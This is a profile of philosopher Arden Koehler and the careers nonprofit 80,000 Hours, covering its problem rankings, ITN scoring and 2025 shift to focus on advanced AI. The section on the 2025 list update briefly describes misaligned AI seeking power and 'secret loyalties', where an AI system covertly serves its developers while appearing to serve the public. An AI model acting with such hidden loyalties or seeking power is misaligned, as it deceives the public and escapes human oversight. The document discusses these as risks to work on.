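# Arden Koehler and 80,000 Hours' advice on AI careers and global priorities

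## Who Arden Koehler is and what 80,000 Hours does

Arden Koehler trained as a philosopher and joined 80,000 Hours in 2019, where she first worked as a researcher and writer and later ran the website. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that offers free research, advice and job listings to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

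Benjamin Todd and the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours. It began as a lecture and then became a student society, according to its *Meet the team*. Niel Bowerman, a physicist by training, became chief executive in January 2024, and by early 2026 there were 50 staff. In its statement of strategy, 80,000 Hours argues that careers advice matters because people spend a huge part of their lives at work, careers differ enormously in how much good they do, and ordinary advice rarely compares careers by the good they do. In 2025 it turned its main effort to the risks of advanced AI. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that it would change course if it came to believe another problem was more pressing.

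Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the community around that project. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the community but writes for a much wider public. It is also EA's biggest recruiter. Its *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for a marketer, cites the community's own EA Survey, in which nearly 60% of people who got involved in EA said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

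Koehler broadly holds to longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do. In a 2025 poll on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's main discussion site, she chose 70% agreement with the claim that far-future effects matter most in deciding what we ought to do. She granted that it is "insanely hard" to know what will affect the far future, and suggested using rough rules, such as asking which actions put the world on course to be doing well in 100 years.

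Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, such as scientific research or running a business. An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people intend. The worry is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might try to disempower humanity to reach its goals.

### Services and audience

People reach the rest of 80,000 Hours' work through its website. The site has profiles of individual world problems, reviews of individual career paths, and a general career guide that Penguin Random House scheduled for publication as a book in May 2026. AI now comes first in the menu, but 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* shows that, as of September 2026, the site still offered profiles of factory farming, global health and climate change alongside those on AI.

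In spring 2026, staff put the site's traffic at 3.5 million visits a year, and a weekly research newsletter goes to 500,000 subscribers. *Content Associate*, an earlier 80,000 Hours job advertisement, puts the number of visitors at "over a million people" a year, which would be about three visits each if both figures described the same year. Visits fell in the second half of 2025, mainly because the marketing team had cut spending on attracting newsletter subscribers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

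The podcast team produces long interviews and now also makes explainers. A separate video team runs AI in Context, a YouTube channel with documentary-style films about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. One film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, had passed 10 million views by May 2026.

80,000 Hours' advisers hold free one-to-one calls, and the team of four aimed for roughly 300 of them in the first quarter of 2026. Its headhunters suggest candidates to hiring managers. In the last quarter of 2025, they counted 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a manager contacted but hadn't previously known of. This figure counts introductions, not hires. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that roughly half the people who eventually got the jobs in these searches had never been in the headhunters' database.

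The job board has the best evidence of results. Based on a survey of 91 organisations, 80,000 Hours attributes around 181 new placements to the board. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, though the board sent them more weak applicants than in 2024. These are 80,000 Hours' own estimates, and they cannot show how many of the people placed would have found similar work anyway.

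### From philosophy to careers advice

Koehler earned an undergraduate degree in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and then a doctorate at New York University, specialising in ethics and attitudes toward time. While she was at NYU, a friend who also studied philosophy suggested she go to an EA Global conference in Berkeley, though she barely knew what EA was. In a profile for the EA movement's website, Koehler recalls a workshop on factory farming at the conference, where another participant argued that eating chicken is worse than eating beef because more animals die per calorie. She had not heard anyone apply numbers to a moral choice like that before, and saw it as a sign of taking seriously what our actions do to others.

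Koehler says she left academic philosophy because she wanted to go beyond thinking about ethics. The discipline emphasizes rigorous argument, she says, but is "theoretical by design". She also says she misses it. In 2025 she wrote that before EA she had not been on track to devote much to doing good, but that she was unsure whether she was doing good now, since the effects of her work are so uncertain that they might even be negative.

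Koehler joined 80,000 Hours in 2019. In April of that year she wrote in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations* (Koehler, 2019) that she was working for the organisation as a writer on contract and would start full-time in September. The newsletter *EA organization updates August 2019* (2019) listed her as the most recent hire and the writer of a new review of philosophy PhDs, and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* has entries under her name from 2019. A 2025 comment of hers says "5 years ago", which points to 2020, but that figure was rounded. The date matters for judging her influence, because 80,000 Hours had by then ranked AI risk first among the world's problems for three years.

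That April post also shows how Koehler thinks about careers advice. Many EA supporters were applying for jobs at EA organisations, not getting them and feeling like failures. Koehler thought 80,000 Hours had accidentally contributed to this. Its staff knew EA organisations best, so they featured them most, even though the best job for most people is elsewhere.

She thought the disappointment came from a mistaken picture, the "big list", which ranks all careers by how much good they do and judges people by their place on it. She had three objections. First, different people's effects depend on each other, so there may be no single ranking even in theory. As an example, she asked whether the crop scientist Norman Borlaug or his mother had more impact. Second, most careers on such a list are closed to any given reader. Third, how much good someone does is a poor measure of how much we should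 admire them. People a century from now will probably do far more good than we can because they will have better technology and more wisdom, and that is no reason to think less of ourselves.

She proposed instead a "personal list" of the options a particular person really has, ranked with consideration for how others will respond. If people should feel guilty at all, it is for neglecting the top of their own list. Shame about a path someone cannot take doesn't motivate them, because they cannot act on it.

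Michael Plant objected in the comments that this proves too much. He argued that if the best career is an entirely personal matter, 80,000 Hours can give no general advice and should close, but if it can give general advice, there is a big list after all. Koehler answered that a ranking for everybody makes little sense, but that one can still ask which paths it would do most good for a specific set of people to read about. This answers the objection, but it makes the recommendations depend on who the readers are, which the site's editors have to keep guessing.

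### Podcasts and interviews

Koehler began appearing on the podcast within months of joining 80,000 Hours. She took part in episode 66, with the philosopher Peter Singer, on how his moral views have changed, and episode 67, with David Chalmers, on the nature and ethics of consciousness. The Chalmers episode came out on 16 December 2019, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of 80,000 Hours Podcast*, and runs to more than four and a half hours. In April 2020 she joined the main host, Robert Wiblin, and the adviser Michelle Hutchinson for an episode about one-to-one careers advice (80,000 Hours, 2020). That year she also interviewed Todd about the organisation's thinking and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI about measuring the inputs to AI progress. The show notes for the Hernandez interview, which appear with 80,000 Hours' *Stuart Russell on the flaws that make today’s AI architecture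 unsafe*, give its purpose as grounding an often abstract debate in measurements.

In a bonus episode from early 2020, when Koehler was about to finish her doctorate, she and Wiblin discuss how demanding morality is. This is the episode closest to her academic field. The background is an old objection to consequentialism, the family of theories in which an act's rightness depends on its results. If I should always do what has the best results, I should give away my spare income every month and most of my free time, until giving more would hurt me more than it helped anyone else. Critics take this as a reason to reject the theory, while someone who accepts it has to live with falling short every day.

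The conversation starts from there. 80,000 Hours lists its questions as whether a person who isn't going to be completely moral should try to be a bit more ethical or give up, whether we should feel angry at injustice, and how far we should ask people to live frugally. A consequentialist can easily answer the first, since results come in degrees and a little more good is better than none. The other two are harder because they concern feelings and demands, which have effects of their own. Anger may move people to act or just wear them out, and asking for too much may put off people who would have given something. Koehler had used the same kind of reasoning in a post the previous spring, when separating what does the most good from how we should feel about ourselves.

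In October 2020, Koehler was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Life Experiments and Philosophical Thinking* (2020), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. The episode covered what 80,000 Hours is, who should become an entrepreneur, cheap experiments people can run on themselves, and useful ways of thinking philosophically.

Her way of questioning people is easiest to see in an October 2024 recording for 80k After Hours, a looser second podcast from 80,000 Hours. Her colleague Matt Reardon, who was leaving for the Institute for Law & AI, was discussing SB 1047, a just-vetoed California bill on AI developers' responsibility for serious harms. Reardon describes at length what lawyers add to AI policy, and Koehler sums it up in one sentence about making big ideas precise enough to hold up against hostile readers. When Reardon says that online platforms let people do things they could have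 done before, she asks whether he meant "couldn't". He didn't, and her question leads him to explain that platforms make such things much easier and therefore much more common.

She then asks whether courts might now hold developers less liable than if nobody had ever proposed the bill. Reardon thinks so. Her last question is why a conservative-leaning person who is wary of adding more laws would have wanted this one. He answers with a story about railway fences, and she clarifies that she was asking only about laws that clarify existing ones. He replies that such laws usually leave the old rule in place and give officials an excuse to do more, but that AI could do enough damage to justify an exception. Koehler says she is persuaded and doesn't press further. She checks words and restates claims before going on, as a philosopher would, and in this conversation she does so more to get a view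 stated clearly than to attack it.

### Running the website

By 2025 Koehler described her job as leading the web programme. Each programme at 80,000 Hours sets its own strategy and works with the chief executive to fit it to the organisation's, but the chief executive has the final say on starting or closing programmes. Within those limits, the web programme's director decides what the website is for. Koehler summarised the internal strategy as having at least three aims for readers: to make them more aware of what transformative AI could do, to get them thinking more in terms of impact, and to put them in better career positions. She also helped with communications because the organisation had no staff for it.

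The director's judgement also affects which subjects get a page. In *All of Arden Koehler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of her posts on the EA Forum, Koehler considers whether the site should have an article on becoming president of the United States. She agrees that trying might be worthwhile for someone. But an article takes up space, staff time and readers' attention, and she would rather cover paths whose end point "at least a healthy handful of readers" could reach. She gave Plant the same answer in 2019, and here she uses it as an editorial rule.

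Koehler is frank about a weakness in how 80,000 Hours consults outside experts. Ideally, an adviser has both deep knowledge of the field and values similar to the organisation's. She says the usual difficulty is finding experts whom the staff know of, trust and can persuade to give their time, and people who share the organisation's values tend to be keener to help. That could bias the advice toward views the staff already hold, even if nobody intends it.

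Koehler was web programme director at 80,000 Hours as of spring 2026. *Open position*, the organisation's advertisement for a web product lead with a May 2026 deadline, gives her that title and says the new hire would report to her, with a managing editor helping to decide which content comes first. That same month she coordinated *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, a recruitment post for the whole organisation. But on 24 November 2026, the staff list in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* included neither Koehler nor anyone else with that title. There is no known announcement of a departure or a new post.

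## How 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world problems it considers most pressing, meaning those where an additional person can do the most good. The most harmful problem may not rank first, because thousands of people may already be working on it and have taken the best opportunities.

In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems and careers?*, posted on the EA Forum on 20 December, Vasco Grilo (2023) asked how staff turn their research into a ranking. Grilo wanted to know whether they combined the personal ratings of staff and advisers, and if so, whose ratings they used and how they weighted them. Koehler had seen the question in advance and answered at length.

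### Surveys, discussion and a point person

Koehler replied that she surveys colleagues and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and staff keep discussing the order among themselves. She also treats the previous list as a prior, a starting estimate to adjust with new evidence, because it reflects earlier research and the views of people like Todd and Wiblin. Instead of a vote, a "point person", who was Koehler for the problem list, decides how to combine all this into one ranking.

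She said this probably gave her own views "an outsized influence", though she put a lot of emphasis on what others thought and wanted a list that 80,000 Hours as a whole could endorse. The formal role was new in 2023, when the organisation had only two research staff. A new article on a problem sometimes changes its rank, but more often the order changes first, after a survey or an event in the world, and any new research follows.

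The process has changed little since. According to 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles*, as of August 2026 the organisation still assigned a point person to the list, had no formula for combining views, and left final editorial decisions to the website director. The version Koehler quoted in 2023 promised to survey experts and advisers "regularly", a word the 2026 version omits. This may be a trivial edit, but staff have also stopped researching problems unrelated to AI, so they have less reason to keep asking experts and advisers about those problems.

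### Three ratios and a sum of scores

Koehler also said that the ITN framework "substantially drives" the staff's views. It compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours usually calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Solvability began as a qualitative score. In February 2017 80,000 Hours redefined it as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. That made it possible to write the whole framework as a product of three ratios, which *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, sets out:

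good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The ratios on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, leaving the quantity that matters to someone choosing a career. Neglectedness matters because one more person increases a field of 100 people by 1% but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives this factor too much weight.

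These quantities differ enormously between problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. It therefore uses a logarithmic scale on which two extra points mean ten times as much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the three scores can be added.

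This comparison uses invented inputs, scored on 80,000 Hours' scales. Ending a certain disease would save 100 million years of healthy life annually. The disease has 10,000 people working on it, and doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem. Removing a certain catastrophic risk would be worth a billion healthy years annually. That problem has 1,000 people working on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person would solve about 0.001% of either problem, but the risk ranks higher because removing it would be worth ten times as much.

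| | Disease | Risk, if doubling solves 1% | Risk, if doubling solves 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Neglectedness | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Solvability | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total score | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Healthy years gained annually from one more person | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The last column changes one input, assuming that doubling the work would solve only 0.01% of the risk. The disease then scores higher than the catastrophe by as much as it scored lower before. It is very hard to know which of the two solvability figures is closer to the truth for a catastrophe that has never happened. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires anticipating the future. When a problem needs new techniques, the score usually comes from a judgement call.

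Scale depends on judgement too. In its scoring table, 80,000 Hours treats a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion healthy years annually, and it calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain". The rankings also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of it.

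Koehler gave two reasons for dropping the numerical scores. The rough calculations behind them weren't driving the staff's views, and the results gave "a misleading sense of precision". The example above supports her second reason, since a two-point lead looks like a finding and one doubtful input can move the total by four. But the scores also made it easier for readers to test the assumptions. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes a quiz that went with the 2016 ranking and let readers vary them. Someone who doubted a solvability estimate could see what followed from changing it. The present list rests on one person's overall judgement, so readers have to work that out for themselves.

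### Three challenges to the method

Grilo wanted 80,000 Hours to rank problems more formally. Professional and amateur forecasters normally combine their estimates with a formula, and Grilo pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, does this too. Grilo knew of no research comparing formulas with informal judgement when there are only a few forecasts to combine, so he asked the staff only to try a formula and see whether the list changed. Grilo also suggested building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drive the staff's views.

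Koehler answered only the suggestion about scoring. She was unsure, but thought it might be worth doing when there were more researchers, and guessed that the scores would still look more precise than they were. Aggregating the rankings would have taken less work. Her surveys already collect people's personal rankings, so she could compare each problem's median rank with the published order to see how much difference the point person makes.

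But a formula can't correct an error that everyone in the survey shares. One commenter asked how 80,000 Hours weighs advisers' longtermist values against their expertise in the subject. Grilo added that all six advisers then listed on the website had close links to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers, including some she had asked only a few quick questions and some who didn't want to appear on the site. She had no formal approach to choosing them and said that it depends on the topic. She cares about an adviser's engineering record for an article on becoming a great software engineer, but values matter a lot more for one on balancing doing good with doing what you love.

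Ranking problems against each other is difficult because specialists are a poor guide to how their field compares with others. People tend to enter a field because they think it's important. 80,000 Hours therefore also seeks advice from generalists who share its values. Its account of its research process acknowledges that if its worldview were deeply mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out and course correct". The group it relies on is fairly small. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation, created the first version of the ITN framework, publishes research that 80,000 Hours often draws on, and is its biggest funder. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish its surveys, so outsiders can't check how much its advisers disagree.

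The philosopher David Thorstad's objection concerns the scale of the top problems. Some longtermists put an astronomical value on even small reductions in existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or has its prospects permanently ruined. In the Grilo thread, a university teacher who comments as mhendric summarised Thorstad as replying that benefits that large require people to reduce the risk and keep it low for a very long time, which is probably more than one career can achieve.

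Some more invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. On average it will survive four centuries, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average to five. But if the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 800 centuries to 1,000. The value of the work depends mostly on how dangerous later centuries will be, and the person doing it has little control over that.

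Koehler said she and her colleagues had discussed Thorstad's argument after hearing it on a podcast. She accepted that reducing existential risk probably doesn't have astronomical value, but thought it could still be very valuable. She agreed that staff therefore can't treat "whether this will reduce existential risk" as a substitute for asking whether something is a top priority. mhendric thought Thorstad had also shown that some models rank risk reduction far above other causes only because they rest on implausible assumptions about background risk.

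Koehler's concession doesn't settle that, because "very valuable" could describe a problem ranked above or below factory farming. 80,000 Hours gives a better answer in the explanation published with its list, as of March 2026. It argues that even someone who cares only about people alive today would plausibly put AI and pandemics first if AI were going to transform the world by 2030. Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to this reasoning, which doesn't rely on the far future but does require AI to be both very dangerous and very close.

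### What the list might be missing

*Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities*, a 2020 EA Forum post, lists dozens of issues that might deserve more attention. The post presents the organisation's views, and Koehler answered comments on it. Staff combined suggestions from six advisers with their own ideas and research, and if an issue came up twice, they took that as a reason to include it. Many of the organisation's advisers guessed that 5–20% of the EA community's resources should go to issues the community hadn't historically worked on. Staff thought the actual share was well below that.

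There are reasons for people to spread out across problems even if the top of the list is right. As more people join a field, each adds less, and someone who explores a new one learns things that others can use. People also have different talents. The post warned that pioneers would have less training and support, and might have to create their own jobs.

Some of the suggestions were speculative, such as governance of outer space. Although nobody is about to settle space, 80,000 Hours argued against leaving the work until later, because treaties are hard to renegotiate once countries have signed them, and a fair division may be easier to agree on while nobody knows which rules would favour them. It also thought that AI might bring settlement forward, and that there would be a rush for agreement once settlement became possible.

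Koehler looked for mistakes in the organisation's outlook more directly in a podcast on 1 September 2020. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), she interviewed her then chief executive about four kinds of longtermism, which differ over when and how people can influence the far future:

- Patient longtermists think that now is no more influential than later times, so they would mostly build up money, knowledge and a movement for future use.
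- Broad urgent longtermists think the next few decades matter unusually much but don't know which dangers are greatest. They favour things that help against many of them, such as preventing wars between great powers.
- Longtermists focused on existential risk think they know the main dangers and want to work on those directly.
- A less popular group also wants to act now, but on other lasting changes, such as which values AI might lock in.

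Koehler asked whether we should be patient if we don't know which moments are influential. Todd thought this uncertainty could favour patience, but that the stakes and our ability to act might outweigh it. He suggested that someone unsure between patience and urgency should lean towards patience, because it keeps options open. Koehler's intuition was the opposite, since missing an urgent danger seems the bigger mistake. Todd conceded that failing to prevent an existential catastrophe would be "the ultimate loss of optionality", and was unsure which side the argument favoured.

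Todd leaned mainly towards the existential-risk view, with patience second, and wondered whether the broad view was getting too little. He said many longtermists might give it 10% of resources, but it seemed to be getting much less than a couple of per cent. He also worried about the effect of publishing a list. Someone who could have been an outstanding psychologist might stretch to become a slightly above-average economist because 80,000 Hours recommended economics. He also said longtermism, "a very new philosophy", might be wrong. If it was, he thought he might turn to climate change, though pandemics and AI could still rank highest.

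Koehler remains a longtermist, though not a certain one. In the 2025 poll, she agreed 70% that far-future effects matter most, explaining that when there is reason to expect an action to improve the long-run future, this is an "extremely strong reason" for it, and usually an overriding one. She has called AI's top ranking her best guess, and doesn't think it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Asked whether 80,000 Hours is set up to lower AI's ranking if it found good reasons to, she said she wanted to think about it more.

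### The list from 2016 to 2026

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, it rated AI that year as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area at the time. The biggest recent revision came on 26 June 2025, in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), which was credited to 80,000 Hours rather than to an individual. Koehler ran the website at the time, but it is unclear from the announcement who decided the new order.

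Until then, the main AI article had been about misaligned systems seeking power for themselves. 80,000 Hours now added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, meaning the risk that small groups or authoritarian leaders use AI to take control and keep it. One way they could do this is through "secret loyalties", where developers train a system to serve them while it appears to serve the public. The new article took over much of the subject matter of an older entry on stable totalitarianism, one of the suggestions in the 2020 post. Staff thought power grabs might be even more important to work on than AI takeover, because so few people were working on them, but also that the problem might turn out to be less pressing than it looked.

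They also removed three "meta" problems: building effective altruism, improving how institutions make decisions, and global priorities research. These are ways of getting better at solving other problems, and staff had never been sure how to rank them against those problems. Articles on all three stayed on the site. The new list covered nuclear weapons under great power conflict and replaced the old separate categories with a single ranking.

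As of March 2026 the order was:

1. Misaligned AI systems that gain power
2. AI-enabled power grabs
3. Catastrophic pandemics
4. A group of emerging issues: digital minds, gradual loss of human control, AI tools for better decisions, space governance, and new weapons made with AI
5. Great power conflict
6. Factory farming
7. Wild animal suffering
8. Global health
9. Climate change

Great power conflict, space governance and wild animal welfare were all in the 2020 post, so some of its suggestions reached the ranking. Climate change has fallen. When Grilo wrote in 2023, it was fifth, and factory farming and global health were outside the top group. Grilo argued that both should rank above climate change, and they now do. 80,000 Hours prioritises factory farming over both global health and climate change because it affects more individuals and gets comparatively little attention. That view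 is based on past research, and the organisation expects its opinions on problems unrelated to AI to go out of date.

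## The decision to concentrate on advanced AI, and Koehler's defence of it

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus most of its new work on AI, which it had ranked first for nine years. Koehler had already written about a similar choice facing the whole EA community. Some members wanted to put fewer resources into "EA per se", her phrase for community building around EA's general principles, and more into separate fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and global health. In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler (2023) guessed that a modest shift was right, but worried that people overrated some of the reasons for it.

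### The 2023 memo

Koehler considered seven reasons and found two of them strong. The first was that people had become more confident that some problems are much more pressing than others, which leaves less to gain from searching for new ones. She accepted this reason on the condition that the extra confidence was justified. She put the same condition on a related argument that general community building may produce results too late if an AI catastrophe could come soon. That argument supports building up AI safety, but not a whole set of separate fields. The second strong reason was that field building had become easier. AI safety was going mainstream, and more community members now had the expertise to work on problems directly.

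Koehler found the other arguments less convincing. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent EA donor. Some people thought the scandal had ruined EA's reputation. Koehler wasn't convinced, and wanted someone to check figures such as blog subscriptions and conference applications before trusting the headlines. Others feared that EA attracts people like Bankman-Fried. She speculated that high stakes and big ambitions attract them, so a field devoted to preventing a catastrophic pandemic might attract them about as much. Separate fields might have fewer competing interests to satisfy, but she doubted that this would last. She also thought it was false that EA community building was otherwise going badly.

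The last complaint was that EA puts too many different things under one label. Koehler quoted a message in which Bowerman, then a fellow programme director, worried that ranking causes against each other made the community easy to attack. He thought it might be better for one group to say it was trying to make powerful AI go well, and for another to say the same about biosecurity. Koehler disagreed. She thought the search for the best ways of doing good was one of EA's most attractive features, and that it was healthy for people to face questions about priorities. Bowerman announced the shift to AI two years later, as chief executive.

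Her positive case for EA itself was mostly about correcting mistakes. It's hard to question whether a field is worthwhile when everyone around you has already committed to it. People in a general community also switch fields more easily, notice questions that fall between them, such as how AI affects nuclear risk, and pay some attention to problems that hardly anyone works on yet. Many of them are still "up for grabs", so they can later move to the most pressing problem. If the community splits up first, it matters much more how people were originally divided.

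A commenter called jackva, who worked on a research team covering several causes, added that single-cause organisations have little incentive to admit that their cause has become less important, especially when raising money. Jaime Sevilla saw the opposite danger, that people who discuss EA in the abstract can easily fool themselves into thinking they are doing good, while concrete work gives them feedback.

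Koehler thought the disagreement might be mainly about how confident we should be that one problem matters most. Someone sure that AI risk is the most pressing problem "arguably shouldn't care much" about what would be lost, though she found even that unclear.

MacAskill replied in July 2023 that much depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes within ten years, a movement devoted to AI safety looks better. If it takes more than thirty, EA looks better, because its members can change direction, it has room for more kinds of skill, and its recruits go on to recruit others. If every member brought in one more every five years, 100 people would become 400 in ten years and 6,400 in thirty. But AI safety groups recruit too, so this favours EA only if it grows faster, and MacAskill did not have time to work out whether it would. His firmer point is that an 18-year-old usually needs at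 least five years to become useful in AI safety, which would use up half of a ten-year window.

Ben West doubted that EA's flexibility matters more when AI takes longer. If society's values became fixed only a year after the first sentient language model, he argued, EA could move people onto the problem at once, whereas over a hundred years an ordinary academic field would grow up around it. West was talking about people already in EA, while MacAskill's student example is about people it has yet to recruit, so both could be right.

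### The new strategy

Bowerman announced the shift on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025. 80,000 Hours argued that frontier AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were serious and few people were working on them, and that people could still influence laws and norms. It concluded that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AI, but not that everyone should work on it. Koehler reviewed the post before publication, mainly to make it clear and short. It is unclear how much she shaped the decision itself.

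Part of the evidence was a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website. A commenter named David objected that an AI could meet the site's criteria for AGI, which included passing some benchmarks and assembling a model car, without being able to replace most knowledge workers. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. Cody Fenwick, a writer at 80,000 Hours, said the forecast date had moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later.

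The shift affected each programme differently:

- The web team would stop writing new articles unrelated to AGI and do little or no research into other careers. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently.
- The podcast had devoted about 12 of its 38 main episodes to AI in 2024. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, expected about 80% over the next two years.
- The job board would keep listing other jobs but set a higher bar for them. Conor Barnes, who works on it, said staff would spend less time looking for roles in global health, animal welfare and climate.
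- Advising changed least, because the team already gave priority to people interested in AI risk.

Staff were to judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, a broader test than whether it was about AI. Biosecurity could qualify, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build. The general career guide went ahead as a book because it would reach more people and get them thinking about impact.

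80,000 Hours said it would need strong reasons to reverse course, which might come from evidence about where AI was heading or how well the strategy was working. It planned to work out which signs would justify a reversal but listed none in the announcement.

80,000 Hours has since revised its view of the timing but kept the strategy. Its page *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now reads "within the next decade". In a footnote, the organisation explains that it still finds 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It puts the probability below one half for each period but gives no exact figures. Keeping the strategy makes sense on MacAskill's reasoning, since even 2035 was less than ten years away.

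In the May 2026 version of its strategy, 80,000 Hours focuses on "existential-scale" issues, such as misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and biological risks that AI makes worse. It considers these the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It also expects AGI "likely by 2040", but says in a footnote that it chose a conservative date to keep the document from becoming outdated, and that this is not its current forecast.

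By then the organisation had grown to 50 staff and wanted more. In that month's recruitment post, Koehler called staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks. When a forum member named Tristan asked why it hadn't grown earlier, she said that not doing so was probably a mistake. Staff had taken the motto "hire slowly, have a high bar" a bit too far, and several changes of chief executive had left the strategy uncertain. One reason 80,000 Hours gave for its 2025 decision to drop other subjects was that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so with a larger staff it might not have had to narrow its focus so much.

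### Objections and replies

Many critics agreed that AI mattered a great deal but still wanted 80,000 Hours to stay broad. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement, zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, cited survey results in which about 30% of people in EA said they wouldn't have got involved if EA hadn't focused on their top cause. Noah, a student organiser at the University of Chicago, expected his group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice, because the group had presented the service as good for all kinds of EA careers.

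Romain's story was perhaps the best evidence that a narrower site could be worse even for AI. Romain found EA while looking for a career that did good, and would probably have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. After years of reading, Romain came to see existential risk as a top priority, donated mostly to AI work, translated the career guide into French and co-founded a fundraising group that expected to pay for several AI jobs. Koehler replied that the site would keep its cause-neutral branding while making the new focus much clearer, and that her team would test different framings on readers. She accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped the urgency of AI would attract older people whom earlier messages hadn't reached.

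Nick Laing found the announcement hurtful to people working on global health and animal welfare, and asked how it could be the best way to bring people into EA. Bowerman apologised for the hurt but said that bringing people into EA wasn't the organisation's purpose. Koehler had already taken this position in an FAQ posted on the same day as her 2023 memo, where she wrote that 80,000 Hours could pursue its mission even if the EA community didn't exist. She put the website's intended audience at about 100,000 people, around ten times the size of the community. 80,000 Hours was then part of a larger EA charity, Effective Ventures, and it became independent in May 2025, according to *80000_Hours's Quick takes* (2023), a running page of short notices.

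Laing replied that whatever its purpose, 80,000 Hours in practice plays an enormous role in getting people into EA. Koehler didn't dispute this. In a separate discussion of survey data, she guessed that the shift would reduce the organisation's contribution to EA's growth "at least slightly". She had abandoned an update to the article on building EA. But she thought the contribution might stay about the same, because the site would still explain EA ideas and link to the community. David Moss, who works on the survey, added that about half of the people 80,000 Hours brings into EA find it passively, for example by searching for "ethical career", and that much of this could continue. He still guessed that broader messages are better at getting people deeply involved.

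Others asked for the AI work to be spun off. Rocky wanted it to have its own name, because a multi-cause careers service built on thirteen years of refinement and trust would be very hard to replace. Håkon made a similar suggestion and worried about the organisation's reputation if AI stalled. Koehler said staff were still considering a second website, but she leaned weakly towards changing the existing one, because a new organisation would take too long to set up and a new site would need time to find an audience. She also thought a cause-impartial organisation should show its existing readers what it considers most pressing. If AI progressed slowly, she told Håkon, their reputation might suffer, but slow progress would probably be better for the world.

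Her practical argument is good, but it also counts against the decision. Anyone who tries to rebuild the general service will also start without the audience and need the same time and work to build one. The careers nonprofit Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already provided some of that service, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider community, said it would keep promoting EA's principles across causes.

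BiologyTranslated (2025), in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, objected to the lack of public consultation. Advance notice would have let groups like Probably Good prepare and given student organisers time to revise courses that relied on the site. One reply, which partly persuaded BiologyTranslated, was that EA's leading institutions had favoured AI for years and 80,000 Hours was now being honest about it. But that doesn't explain why the notice had to be so short. Koehler conceded a related point about the announcement's tone, saying she wished she had done more to show that staff had thought carefully about the trade-offs and knew what they were giving up.

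Geoffrey Miller criticised the strategy because he saw no credible way for AGI to go well and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop it. Koehler said that working out how a pause could happen would fit the new focus, and that a pause would probably help if everyone kept to it. But she was less pessimistic than Miller about making AI safe, and she doubted more than he did that the whole world could be persuaded to give up such a commercially exciting technology.

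### Whether the analysis is finished

Matt Reardon, Koehler's former colleague, made a more philosophical complaint later in 2025. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, he argued that people and organisations were treating EA's ideas as no longer needed once those ideas had pointed them to the right problem. His clearest example was 80,000 Hours. Comparing causes had been its central task, but, he wrote, "They're now effectively saying the analysis is done".

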